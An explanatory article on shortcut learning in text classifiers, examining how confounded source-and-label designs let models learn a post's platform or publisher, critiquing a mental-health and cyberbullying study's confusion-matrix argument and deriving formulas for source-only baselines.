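# Content or source? Testing text classifiers for shortcut learning with cross-source confusion matrices

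## What is a shortcut, and how does the source of a text become one?

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list. Researchers have built classifiers that flag suicidal posts on social media, separate reliable news from unreliable news, find mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes and catch malicious prompts before they reach a chatbot. A classifier can assign the right labels for a reason its builders did not intend. If every suicidal post in a collection comes from one web forum and every other post comes from somewhere else, a classifier can label them all correctly just by recognising the forum. Researchers call this kind of rule a shortcut.

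Some researchers use a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a classifier mistakes each label for another, to argue that their own classifier has not taken a shortcut. Whether the argument works depends on how the labels in the collection correspond to the source of each text, meaning the platform, forum, publisher, hospital or dataset it came from.

### Training, testing and the confusion matrix

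The builders of a modern classifier train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect texts with known labels and split them. On one part, the training set, they run a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. They hold back another part, the test set, and count the program's mistakes on it to find out how it does on new texts.

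Researchers usually pick the test texts at random. This keeps them similar to the training texts, but it also leaves the same sources on both sides. If a collection has forty publishers, a random split will put nearly every publisher in both sets, so a program that has learned a publisher's style in training can still use it in the test. The alternative is to split by source. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026), a study of propaganda detection, used both a random 80–10–10 split into training, validation and test sets and a split that gave each set its own news sources. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) has a rule never to split row by row when rows share a natural unit such as a magazine, a court or a company. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) found that the accuracy of every model they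 tested dropped by more than 10% when the training and test sets had no website in common.

A confusion matrix shows the test results in more detail than a single accuracy figure. Its rows are true labels and its columns are predicted labels, so the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the number of items from group *i* that the classifier put in group *j*. This definition follows the documentation for *sklearn.metrics.confusion_matrix* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library.

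A real example comes from DiPietro, Hazari and Vosoughi (2022), in *Robin*, which describes a corpus of 1.1 million posts from Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits. The corpus labels every post from the subreddit r/SuicideWatch as suicidal and every post from 13 other subreddits as non-suicidal. To check those labels, the researchers paid five people per post to judge 1,000 posts and took the majority vote. Here the voters stand in for the classifier, and the corpus label counts as the truth:

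| True label | Predicted suicidal | Predicted non-suicidal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal | 398 | 102 | 500 |
| Non-suicidal | 13 | 487 | 500 |

The correct answers, 885 of 1,000, lie on the diagonal. *Recall* is the share of truly suicidal posts that the voters found, 398 of 500, or 0.80. *Precision* is the share of posts they called suicidal that truly were, 398 of 411, or 0.97. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.87 here. It is low if either one is low.

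With more than two labels, each label has its own precision, recall and F1. The macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* (Ajayi, Kachweka and colleagues, 2025) reports it for a classifier with ten labels. Other studies use AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive text above a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

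### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard reference for the term, defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions. It distinguishes them from other rules by the data on which each rule works. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on a random test set, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works. A shortcut and the intended rule can therefore earn identical scores when the test set is a random draw from the same collection as the training data.

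Their smallest demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network learned to classify the pictures by position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape. Sorting by shape and sorting by position gave the same labels for every training picture, so the training data couldn't show which rule was intended.

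Another of their cases is much closer to text classification. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and hospitals differ in how many of their patients have pneumonia. It could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital's usual rate, with little information about the lungs. The shortcut worked even though the correlation between hospital and disease was not perfect in this case.

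Researchers use the word "confounder" inconsistently. In causal inference, a confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, as age influences both kidney disease and mortality. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that machine-learning papers often use the word for the shortcut feature itself. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) treat confounding as one of three mechanisms that generate shortcuts, alongside selection bias and features that the label itself produces.

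### Why one label so often means one source

*NELA-GT-2018* (2019), which presents a large news collection, explains that many learning algorithms need thousands of labelled examples and that an expert can take considerable time to verify a single article. Rating each publisher once and applying that rating to all its articles is much faster, and new articles have a label as soon as they appear. According to *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), most datasets for predicting the political ideology of news articles were labelled this way. The paper repeats a warning from earlier work on propaganda that a system may learn to model the source of an article instead of solving its task.

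On social media, the forum takes the place of the publisher, and there is a better reason to use it than saving effort. DiPietro and colleagues object that the common alternative, searching for keywords, builds the researchers' own idea of suicidal language into the data. It also makes the task too easy, they argue, because the suicidal posts then contain words that the researchers chose in advance. Taking everything from r/SuicideWatch avoids both problems. Hasan and Saquer (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer and LSTM Models for Detecting Suicidal Ideation*, did the same and drew their non-suicidal posts from five other subreddits, including r/geopolitics and r/confidence.

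A similar problem arises in research on detecting machine-written text, where human texts come from websites and machine texts come straight from a language model. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, tested a baseline that used only the source identifier. On a corpus of 1,882 Russian documents, its median AUROC was 1.0.

The labels can still be largely correct. The voters agreed with the *Robin* labels on 885 of 1,000 posts, and Hasan and Saquer found near-perfect agreement when they annotated 756 of their posts by hand. But a program can learn the shortcut even from correct labels, because it can predict them by recognising the forum. Wrong labels favour the shortcut. If a post on r/SuicideWatch is not suicidal, training counts a correct reading of the post as an error and a prediction based on the forum as correct.

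*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits a fake-news corpus whose real articles all come from one newswire. It describes the general problem by representing a document as *d* = (*s*, *c*), where *c* is the content that bears on the label *y* and *s* is the publisher's signature of style, formatting and editorial habit. The mutual information *I*(*s*; *y*) measures how much the signature reveals about the label. It is far higher in a corpus with separate publishers for each label than in the setting where the classifier will be used. Training minimises errors on the corpus, so it does not favour *c* over *s*, and if *s* is easier to extract, the model will use it. Adding more articles from the same publishers does not help, because they carry the same correlation.

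This argument is about what training rewards, and training does not push a model away from content either. Experiments are needed to show how much a given model relies on the source. *Yesterday's News* (2024), a study of misinformation detectors, found models that overfit to particular publishers, but concluded that the ability to recognise publishers could not entirely explain the models' performance.

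### How a text gives its source away

A classifier normally receives the text without the name of the forum or publisher. To exploit the source, it needs source cues, which are features that reveal where the text came from. These cues differ with the kind of source.

A platform's rules, format and customs leave traces in its texts, called platform artefacts. Posts on the subreddit r/tifu always begin with the letters "TIFU", so DiPietro and colleagues deleted those letters. They also point out that Twitter posts are artificially short and full of the site's own abbreviations. A publisher leaves its house style, typography and often an author's biography at the foot of the page. A dataset is also a source, even when it shares a platform with another dataset, because its makers chose the period, search terms, cleaning steps and sometimes a template for the texts. In collections of prompts for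 testing chatbot safety, the dataset is the source that matters most. Fomin (2026) suggests in *When Benchmarks Lie* that a classifier with near-perfect scores may have learned only that text formatted like one attack dataset is malicious and text formatted like the Enron emails, a well-known archive of office correspondence, is benign.

Some features are hard to classify as either content or source cues. Hasan and Saquer (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, found URLs in 26.1% of the posts from their control subreddits and in 3.0% of the posts from mental health subreddits. The mental health posts were also longer, averaging 1,285 characters against 852. They read these differences as signs of a more personal and emotional way of writing. That may be partly right, but in the same suite's suicide dataset, the suicidal posts are shorter than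 the rest, averaging 851 characters against 1,053. The comparison forums there include r/TrueOffMyChest, which is for confessions, whereas the controls in the first dataset come from subreddits on subjects like politics, sports and bicycle touring. At least some of the difference in length probably comes from the choice of forums. A classifier that used length would do well on each dataset but would have to reverse its rule between them.

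### Confounded and crossed designs

Whether source cues can stand in for the label depends on how labels and sources combine in the collection, and a table of counts is enough to show it. These are the 37,821 posts that Hasan and Saquer used in 2024:

| Label | r/SuicideWatch | Five other subreddits |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal | 18,566 | 0 |
| Non-suicidal | 0 | 19,255 |

This design is confounded because each label comes entirely, or in milder cases mostly, from its own source. The collection has no r/SuicideWatch posts labelled "non-suicidal" and no posts from elsewhere labelled "suicidal", so neither the training data nor the test data can show whether a classifier relies on the content or the forum.

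In a crossed design each label occurs in more than one source, and each source contains more than one label. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, worked with 4,405 passages on patients' social history. Some came from notes on chronic pain patients at the University of Washington (UW), the others from discharge notes of intensive-care patients in a database called MIMIC-III. The label is whether the passage documents past or current drug abuse:

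| Label | UW | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 1,040 | 371 |
| No drug abuse | 1,488 | 1,506 |

All four cells contain passages, so a classifier that relied only on the hospital would make many mistakes, which would show up in testing. Ranking the passages by hospital alone gives an AUROC of about 0.62 on these counts, whereas ranking by source alone in the Reddit table gives an AUROC of 1.

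Still, 0.62 is better than guessing. The label applies to 41.1% of the UW passages and 19.8% of the MIMIC-III ones, a gap that Ding and colleagues attribute more to differences in sampling than to any real difference in drug abuse. A model can learn the wording typical of UW notes and raise its estimate that the label applies wherever that wording appears, much as the X-ray model did with its metal tokens. Ding and colleagues call this confounding by provenance. Crossing the design weakens the shortcut and makes it easier to detect, but the correlation would disappear only if each label made up the same proportion of every source.

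Crossed collections need not take much more work to build. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) sorts 87,637 French news articles by topic, using the section names in 13 publishers' web addresses as labels. It ranks candidate topics by volume and by how many publishers used them, and drops regional news (a section at only five publishers) and opinion (six). Crossing sources with topics is possible because a newspaper covers both politics and sport. It is much harder when the label is a judgement on the publisher, as it is for unreliable news.

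Source and label can also be confounded in one part of a large benchmark and crossed in another. Fomin assembled 18 datasets of prompts and merged two of them for evaluation. Of the resulting 17, six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign prompts and six contain both. In the eleven datasets with a single label, recognising the dataset is enough to determine the label.

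## How has the confusion matrix been used to argue that a classifier reads content?

Ajayi and colleagues wanted a single classifier to screen social media posts for both mental health problems and cyberbullying, with human moderators reviewing whatever it flagged. Their mental health posts came mostly from Reddit and their cyberbullying posts from Twitter, so a classifier could have told the two groups apart by platform. In their study, which went online in November 2025 and appeared in conference proceedings in January 2026, they used a confusion matrix to argue that their classifier had not done this.

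### Ten classes from three collections

The researchers took all their data from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. They merged three collections into one of 274,150 posts and drew a test set of 6,000 posts with nearly the same mix of classes:

| Class | Where the posts came from | Whole collection | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | r/SuicideWatch | 116,027 | 2,557 |
| Non-suicide | r/teenagers | 115,983 | 2,549 |
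| Anxiety | Facebook and Twitter | 3,841 | 80 |
| Bipolar disorder | Subreddits on the condition | 2,777 | 55 |
| Stress | Subreddits on stress | 2,585 | 50 |
| Personality disorder | Subreddits on the condition | 1,077 | 20 |
| Religion cyberbullying | Twitter | 7,997 | 175 |
| Age cyberbullying | Twitter | 7,992 | 175 |
| Ethnicity cyberbullying | Twitter | 7,955 | 172 |
| Gender cyberbullying | Twitter | 7,916 | 167 |

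The suicide and non-suicide classes make up 85% of the collection. Both come from one dataset, in which each post is labelled according to the forum it came from. According to Baselight's *Suicide And Depression Detection*, a copy of the dataset's Kaggle description, the dataset's creator collected every post made to r/SuicideWatch between December 2008 and January 2021 and labelled them all "suicide". The non-suicide posts come from r/teenagers.

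Ajayi and colleagues took the next four classes from a collection that already combined older datasets. Baselight's *Unlocking Mental Health Patterns through Statements*, also a copy of a Kaggle description, lists nine of these datasets and seven labels. Four students labelled the anxiety posts by hand, but the makers of the stress data didn't explain in detail how they chose their labels. Anxiety is also the only mental health class that didn't come from Reddit.

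Wang, Fu and Lu (2020) compiled the cyberbullying tweets in *SOSNet*. They pooled six existing Twitter datasets and sorted the abusive tweets by hand according to what the bully was attacking. This gave them 6,489 tweets about gender but only 165 about age and 272 about ethnicity, so they collected more by automated search. For each class, they started with a typical phrase, such as "middle school" for age, and found the words most characteristic of the tweets that matched it. They searched Twitter for the top three words together, added the results and repeated this until the list of words settled. They then had 10,010 age tweets and 10,277 gender tweets, of which about 98% and 37% respectively came from the search. Finally, they sampled 8,000 tweets per class.

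Wang and colleagues acknowledge that searching by keyword may have narrowed the vocabulary of each class. Their dataset also includes 8,000 tweets without cyberbullying and 8,000 with other kinds of cyberbullying. Ajayi and colleagues included neither group among their ten classes, so every tweet they took from this dataset is an example of cyberbullying.

### Cleaning, balancing and training

Ajayi and colleagues converted every post to lower case and deleted web addresses, user mentions and all characters other than letters and digits. This removed some obvious platform artefacts, such as the @ sign before a Twitter username, but left each post's vocabulary and most of its length. They also removed duplicates so that the same post could not appear in both the training and test data.

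They then used a procedure they call "split-then-balance". They put 80% of the posts in a training set and 20% in a test set, with the same class proportions in each, and then balanced the training classes. They cut the large classes to 2,400 posts each and enlarged the small ones with altered copies of existing posts, made by swapping, inserting or deleting random words or by substituting synonyms. Personality disorder, for example, went from 714 training posts to 2,387. The order matters because balancing first could have put a post in the training set and an altered copy of it in the test set.

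To check the labels, two of the researchers annotated 300 posts without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One annotator's kappa with the original labels was 0.71, and the other's was 0.94.

Their simplest model, a logistic regression on weighted word counts, reached an accuracy of 0.82 and a macro F1 of 0.67. Three others, which used fixed numerical summaries of each post from the language model BERT, did worse. The best results came from fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the whole language model on the labelled posts. Fine-tuned BERT reached an accuracy of 0.87. MentalBERT, a version that already had extra training on Reddit's mental health forums, reached 0.92 after fine-tuning, with a macro F1 of 0.76. The researchers also gave the task to GPT-OSS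 120B, a much larger general-purpose model, without fine-tuning it. They had to discard 31.6% of its answers because they matched none of the ten labels.

MentalBERT's F1 was 0.96 for both the suicide and religion cyberbullying classes but 0.46 for stress and 0.32 for personality disorder.

### The argument from the matrix

Ajayi and colleagues make two observations about MentalBERT's errors. One is that they are concentrated between classes with related meanings, such as anxiety and stress. The other is that very few posts were assigned to a class in the wrong group. Adding up the ten classes gives a matrix with two rows and two columns:

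| True group | Predicted mental health | Predicted cyberbullying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 5,188 | 123 | 5,311 |
| Cyberbullying | 10 | 679 | 689 |
| Total | 5,198 | 802 | 6,000 |

The model labelled 2.3% of the mental health posts as cyberbullying and 1.5% of the cyberbullying posts as mental health. The researchers say this pattern "refutes the hypothesis of the model learning spurious platform heuristics" and confirms that the model is doing the intended task. They also rely on this conclusion when they attribute some classes' lower scores to the difficulty of the material. They say they have not tested the model on other platforms.

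The argument depends on an unstated premise, that a model relying on the platform would have made many more cross-group errors.

One of their examples shows why errors between related classes can look like evidence that a classifier reads content. In a post from the bipolar class, a user wrote of wanting to kill themselves, and MentalBERT labelled the post as suicidal with a confidence of 1.000. This counts as an error, but a human reader might well choose the same label. The example makes it plausible that the model responds to suicidal language. However, both classes come from Reddit, so the example doesn't show whether the model uses platform cues to separate Reddit posts from Twitter posts.

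### Counting the same errors in other ways

The two percentages are row-wise rates, which divide the errors by the number of posts that truly belong to each group. One can also divide the same errors by the number of posts the classifier assigned to each group, or by the total number of errors. The calculations that follow use the study's published figures but do not appear in the study.

The row-wise rates are fairly precise. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is 1.9% to 2.8% for the mental health posts and 0.8% to 2.7% for the cyberbullying posts. The second interval is wider because it is based on only ten errors. The intervals overlap so much that there is no good evidence of a real difference between the rates. They account only for chance in which posts landed in the test set. Retraining the model from a different random start or using a different collection of posts would add some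 variation.

Reading down the columns gives a less favourable figure. Of the 802 posts MentalBERT predicted to be cyberbullying, 123, or 15%, were mental health posts. Of the 5,198 it predicted to be mental health posts, only 10, or 0.2%, were cyberbullying. The columns differ so much because the test set has nearly eight mental health posts for every cyberbullying post, so misclassifying even a small fraction of the mental health posts adds many errors to the cyberbullying column. If the groups were the same size and the row-wise rates stayed the same, the 15% would fall to 2.3%. The higher figure matters to a moderator whose posts arrive in these proportions, but it is not in itself a sign that the model relies on the platform.

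The researchers' first observation was about where the errors are concentrated, so the share of errors that cross between the groups is more relevant to it. MentalBERT's accuracy of 0.92 on 6,000 posts means it made about 480 errors, and the 133 cross-group errors are about 28% of these. The class-by-class results suggest a total closer to 500, which would make the share about 27%.

If each misclassified post were given one of its nine wrong labels at random, about 46% of errors would be cross-group errors. This figure reflects the number of errors in each group and the fact that four of the nine wrong labels for a mental health post are cyberbullying labels, while six of the nine for a cyberbullying post are mental health labels. The observed share of cross-group errors is well below 46%, which supports the claim that errors stay within the groups.

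But some labels are much more common than others, so a stricter comparison would weight the random choice by label frequency. *DisSent* (2017) makes this kind of comparison for a model that predicts which connecting word, such as "but" or "because", joins two parts of a sentence. The model tended to mistake rare words for common ones, so the researchers checked whether it confused similar words more often than word frequency alone would predict. It did, most often by choosing "but" where the text had "although".

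On the stricter comparison, however, MentalBERT made slightly more cross-group errors than chance would produce. If each wrong label were drawn in proportion to how common it is in the test set, only about 24% of the errors would be cross-group errors, because cyberbullying labels are rare there. It isn't obvious which comparison is fairer. MentalBERT trained on classes of nearly equal size, which favours the first, but most test posts come from two classes, which favours the stricter one. The evidence that errors are concentrated within the groups is therefore weaker than the raw percentages suggest.

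### Which posts did the model get wrong?

The suicide dataset supplies 5,106 of the 5,311 test posts (96%) in the "mental health" group. Nearly half of the group, 2,549 posts, are non-suicide posts from r/teenagers, which were included for comparison and need not concern mental health. The other four classes supply only 205 posts. The 2.3% rate therefore mainly measures how often MentalBERT misclassified posts from r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers as cyberbullying. The rate for the four smaller classes could be anywhere from zero to 17%, because the model made 35 errors on them and the published rates do not show how many were cross-group.

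Recall and precision make it possible to work out roughly how many posts each class lost and gained. A class loses a post when the model gives that post another label, and gains one when the model wrongly adds a post from elsewhere:

| Class | Recall | Precision | Posts lost | Posts wrongly gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.94 | 0.99 | 153 | 24 |
| Non-suicide | 0.89 | 0.97 | 280 | 70 |
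| Anxiety | 0.89 | 0.52 | 9 | 66 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.80 | 0.62 | 11 | 27 |
| Stress | 0.82 | 0.32 | 9 | 87 |
| Personality disorder | 0.70 | 0.21 | 6 | 53 |
| Religion cyberbullying | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5 | 9 |
| Age cyberbullying | 0.95 | 0.96 | 9 | 7 |
| Ethnicity cyberbullying | 0.97 | 0.86 | 5 | 27 |
| Gender cyberbullying | 0.93 | 0.61 | 12 | 99 |

Every error is a loss for one class and a gain for another, so the last two columns should have the same total. They add up to 499 and 469 because of rounding. Half a percentage point of recall in either of the two big classes is about 13 posts. The figures for the small classes are more exact.

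These figures don't fit the researchers' main example, anxiety and stress. They say confusion between related classes like these is the most common kind of error, but MentalBERT misclassified only nine anxiety posts and nine stress posts. Confusion between the two classes therefore accounts for at most 18 errors out of roughly 500. The model wrongly labeled 87 posts as stress, but at least 77 of them came from classes other than anxiety.

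Most of the errors, about 433, were on posts from the suicide dataset. Some were swaps between suicide and non-suicide, but no more than about 120, because few posts were wrongly given either label. At most another 123 went to cyberbullying. That leaves at least 165 or so that MentalBERT labelled as anxiety, stress, bipolar disorder or personality disorder, including at least a hundred from r/teenagers. A likely reason is that stress was as common as suicide in the balanced training set, whereas the test set has 50 stress posts and 2,557 suicide posts. A model that predicts stress too often will therefore make many mistakes of this kind. The researchers' definition counts these as same-group errors, but an ordinary post from r/teenagers and a post about a personality disorder are not obviously related in meaning.

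Most of the 123 mental health posts that the classifier labelled as cyberbullying probably went to the gender cyberbullying class. Allowing for rounding, the classifier wrongly put between 98 and 101 posts in that class. It misclassified at most 21 posts from the other three cyberbullying classes combined, so at least 77 of the posts wrongly labelled as gender cyberbullying must have come from the mental health group. The number is therefore between 77 and 101, or 63% to 82% of the 123. Precision and recall are not enough to find the exact number, which would require the full ten-by-ten matrix.

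The words typical of each class suggest a reason. Ajayi and colleagues list "joke", "gay", "bitch" and "just" among the most characteristic words of the gender class, and words like "muslim" and "islamic" for the religion class. Teenagers on Reddit probably use the first set of words more often, including in posts that bully no one. Even in the original setting, where Wang and colleagues tested a classifier on tweets alone, gender and "other" were the classes it confused most.

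The precision and recall of the logistic regression on word counts imply that it labelled between about 3% and 4% of the mental health posts as cyberbullying, not far above MentalBERT's 2.3%. The regression has no information about word order beyond pairs of neighbouring words, so a low cross-group error rate on this collection doesn't require much understanding of a post.

### Similar arguments in other studies

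Other researchers have treated errors between similar classes as a good sign. Haunss and Blessing (2024), in *Revisiting the Exit from Nuclear Energy in Germany with NLP*, sorted political demands from two German newspapers into categories such as "Phase-out (fast)" and "Investment in renewable energy". Their program compared each demand with one example sentence per category and chose the closest match. Many of its errors were between neighbouring categories, and they call this pattern "an indicator of the high level of semantic understanding the model delivers".

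Haunss and Blessing's design leaves less room for a source shortcut because the program never trained on the labelled newspaper articles, so it couldn't have learned to link one newspaper's style with one category. But one of their examples shows that similar wording can hide a difference in meaning. The program put some calls for a fast phase-out under "Hasty action", a category for warnings from supporters of nuclear power against moving too quickly. Haunss and Blessing find the mistake understandable because both kinds of demand are about speed. But the two categories belong to opposite sides of the debate, and the project aimed to map who agreed with whom.

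*Text classification models for the automatic detection of nonmedical prescription medication use* compares a classifier's errors with disagreements among human annotators. The classifier sorted tweets about prescription drugs into abuse, ordinary consumption, mere mention and unrelated. Only 42 of its 581 errors (7.2%) involved the unrelated class, even though that class is in three of the six possible pairs of classes. The corresponding share of human disagreements was 5.5%, and the researchers take the similarity as a sign of robust performance. This comparison is better evidence than an impression of which classes seem close, because the annotators had read the tweets. All the texts were tweets, so the platform could not have given away the label.

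Without an outside standard like that, it is easy to find a relationship between two classes after seeing the errors. *CLIN-LLM*, which presents a system for diagnosing 24 diseases from symptom descriptions, attributes the system's few errors largely to overlapping symptoms. One of its examples is chickenpox and impetigo, which both cause skin lesions. Another is bronchial asthma and hypertension, but hypertension usually has no symptoms. *DRAGON* (2026), on sorting software projects by topic, is more careful. It finds that errors cluster among related topics, such as "web application" and "website", but leaves the question of whether they reflect real closeness in meaning to further analysis.

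Errors between related classes can also come from how a dataset was put together. *Efficient or Powerful?* (2025) examines a mental illness classifier that often confused depression with personality disorder. It suggests that the two classes overlap emotionally, but also that the labels may be inconsistent. The data came from several earlier studies, each with its own labels, and definitions that worked well in one study may not have matched those in another. If so, two posts with similar content could have different labels because they came from different studies.

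## Would a classifier that read only the source produce a different matrix?

A classifier that relied on the platform could have produced nearly the same matrix as MentalBERT on Ajayi and colleagues' collection, because almost all the mental health posts came from Reddit and all the cyberbullying posts came from Twitter. Ajayi and colleagues assume that such a classifier would have made many more cross-group errors than MentalBERT did.

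### A classifier that checks the source first

Suppose a classifier first predicts the platform from cues like length and vocabulary, then assigns Reddit posts to the mental health group and Twitter posts to the cyberbullying group. It then uses the post's content to choose a label within that group. This classifier is a source-only baseline for the choice of group, because content doesn't affect that choice.

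If the classifier misjudged the platform of 2% of posts and, within the right group, picked the wrong label 7% of the time, then of 1,000 mental health posts from Reddit it would label 20 as cyberbullying, give about 69 the wrong mental health label and get about 911 right. About 23% of its errors would cross groups, compared with 27% or 28% for MentalBERT. The rest would tend to be between labels with similar meanings, because it uses content to choose a label within each group. It might well label the bipolar post about suicide as suicidal, as MentalBERT did. A classifier that used a platform shortcut would therefore produce both of the patterns that Ajayi and colleagues offer as evidence against one.

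The second step could also rely on source cues, since the suicide and non-suicide classes each come from their own subreddit. One of the ten most characteristic words of the non-suicide class is "filler", which is more likely a habit of the subreddit than a sign that someone is not suicidal. *CautionSuicide* (2024) reports a neural network that separated these two classes with 94.3% accuracy on what appears to be the same Kaggle data. A network that only recognised the two subreddits could have scored just as well.

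Scimeca, Oh and colleagues studied the general problem with pictures of simple shapes in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021). In their training pictures, colour, size, shape and orientation always varied together, so a network could learn the three labels from any one of them. They call this a diagonal dataset because, in a grid of every combination of features, only the cells on the diagonal contain training pictures. To find out which feature the networks had learned, they tested them on all the combinations, including pictures whose colour belonged with one label and whose shape belonged with another. All three types of network classified by colour almost every time. Two of them matched the labels for the other features only a third of the time, no better than guessing. A confounded text collection is diagonal in the same sense, because its content and source vary together.

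### The error rates to expect

Let *q* be the share of a group's texts that come from its usual source, and let *e* be the rate at which a classifier misreads the source. A source-only baseline makes a cross-group error when a text comes from the usual source and the classifier misreads it. It also makes one when a text comes from the other group's usual source and the classifier reads that source correctly. Adding the two cases gives

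cross-group error rate = *qe* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*).

A classifier that reads only content makes cross-group errors at some other rate, *d*. This depends on how far the contents of the two groups overlap, and the mix of sources makes no difference to it. With *e* and *d* both at 0.02, the rates are as follows:

| Share from the usual source (*q*) | Usual source, misread | Other source, read correctly | Source-only total | Content reader |
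|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.80 | 1.6% | 19.6% | 21.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.50 | 1.0% | 49.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% |

When *q* is 1, both classifiers make cross-group errors on 2% of texts, and a larger test set of the same kind would not help tell them apart. When *q* is 0.8, the source-only baseline makes more than ten times as many cross-group errors as the content reader. Nearly all the extra errors are on minority-source texts, which come from the other group's usual source.

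The formula also gives a check that works without a measured *e*. If *q* is more than half, the source-only rate can't be lower than 1 − *q*, the share of minority-source texts. An observed rate clearly below that share therefore rules out a source-only baseline.

Ajayi and colleagues' matrix does not pass this check. In the mental health group, only the 80 anxiety posts (1.5% of the group) could have come from Twitter, and MentalBERT's cross-group error rate for the group was 2.3%. Even if all 80 came from Twitter, a source-only baseline that misidentified the source of 0.8% of posts would match that rate. For the cyberbullying posts, *q* is 1, and a baseline that misidentified the source of 1.5% of them would match that row too.

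### Source-only classifiers in practice

Zhou and colleagues came close to building a source-only baseline for news. They randomly shuffled the "reliable" and "unreliable" labels among the news sites, so a model could predict a label only by recognising the site. Given the headline and article, RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, reached an accuracy of 95.0%, compared with 96.9% on the true labels and 50% for guessing. The gap was wider with headlines alone, where accuracy was 74.4% on the shuffled labels and 85.2% on the true ones.

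Zhou and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that models trained on the true labels were also memorising sites. The experiment shows that a model given the full article can reach almost the same accuracy by memorising sites. It is weaker evidence that the original models did so, since a model that can recognise sites may still use content when content helps.

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example from medicine. It examined a popular collection of brain scans that its maker had merged from three sources. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple classifier on properties of the image files, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings, but not on the images themselves. It separated scans with tumours from scans without them at a balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for each class) of 0.959. Standard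 image networks trained on the scans did about equally well. Those networks received only resized pixels, so they couldn't have used the file properties directly. Vangala and colleagues point out that their probe measures how closely source and label correspond, not how a given network reaches its answers. But the probe takes only minutes to run, and if a network does no better, its score is weak evidence that it recognises tumours.

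The formula also predicts that a source-only classifier will give nearly all images from a single new source the same label. Dadrast and Usefi (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, trained two networks on tumour images from one collection and healthy images from another, then tested them on a third collection that contained both. The better network found 99.5% of the tumours, but its published precision and recall imply that it also labelled about 94% of the healthy images as tumours. Its accuracy was 0.53. When the researchers retrained it on images of both kinds from both training collections, it mislabelled only about 22% of the healthy images and its accuracy rose to 0.89. The retraining also used more images, so the mixing may not explain all of the improvement, but the original failure is very close to what a source-only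 rule would produce.

### Weighing the two explanations

An observation is evidence for one explanation over another to the extent that it was more probable under that explanation. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the first probability by the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism, the view that statisticians should be concerned only with such comparisons. Bayesians also multiply the ratio by the odds they gave the two explanations beforehand. On either view, an observation with a ratio of 1 favors neither explanation.

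The same error count can be strong evidence or none, depending on *q*. Suppose a classifier makes two cross-group errors on 100 randomly chosen texts from one group, and *e* and *d* are both 0.02. If *q* is 1, a source-only baseline and a content reader are equally likely to produce this result, so the ratio is 1. If *q* is 0.8, the baseline would make about 21 errors on average, and the ratio is about 17 million to one in favour of the content reader.

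In practice *e* and *d* will rarely be equal, and in a test set of several thousand texts even a small difference between them could produce a large ratio. But a researcher would have to measure both rates separately to know which explanation the ratio favours, and Ajayi and colleagues measured neither. Without those measurements, one can choose values of *e* and *d* that fit the matrix equally well. "Refutes" is therefore far too strong a word for the matrix as a whole.

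### Estimating partial reliance

Most classifiers probably use a mixture of source cues and content. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that a classifier chooses the group by source for a share *r* of texts and by content for the rest. Its cross-group error rates are then

- on texts from the usual source, *u* = *re* + (1 − *r*)*d*
- on minority-source texts, *m* = *r*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *r*)*d*.

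Subtracting one from the other removes *d* and leaves *m* − *u* = *r*(1 − 2*e*), so

*r* = (*m* − *u*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*).

If a classifier sends 2% of the usual-source texts (*u*) and 30% of the minority-source texts (*m*) to the wrong group, and *e* is 0.02, then *r* is 0.28 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.29. Without minority-source texts, *m* can't be measured, and *u* alone may not be enough to estimate *r*. For example, when *e* and *d* are both 0.02, *u* is 2% for any *r* from 0 to 1.

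This estimate assumes that the content of minority-source texts is as easy to classify as that of the others. A real network may also use both kinds of cue in every text and rely on the source mainly when the content is unclear. *r* is therefore best read as a summary of the classifier's behaviour, without implying that the classifier switches between two methods.

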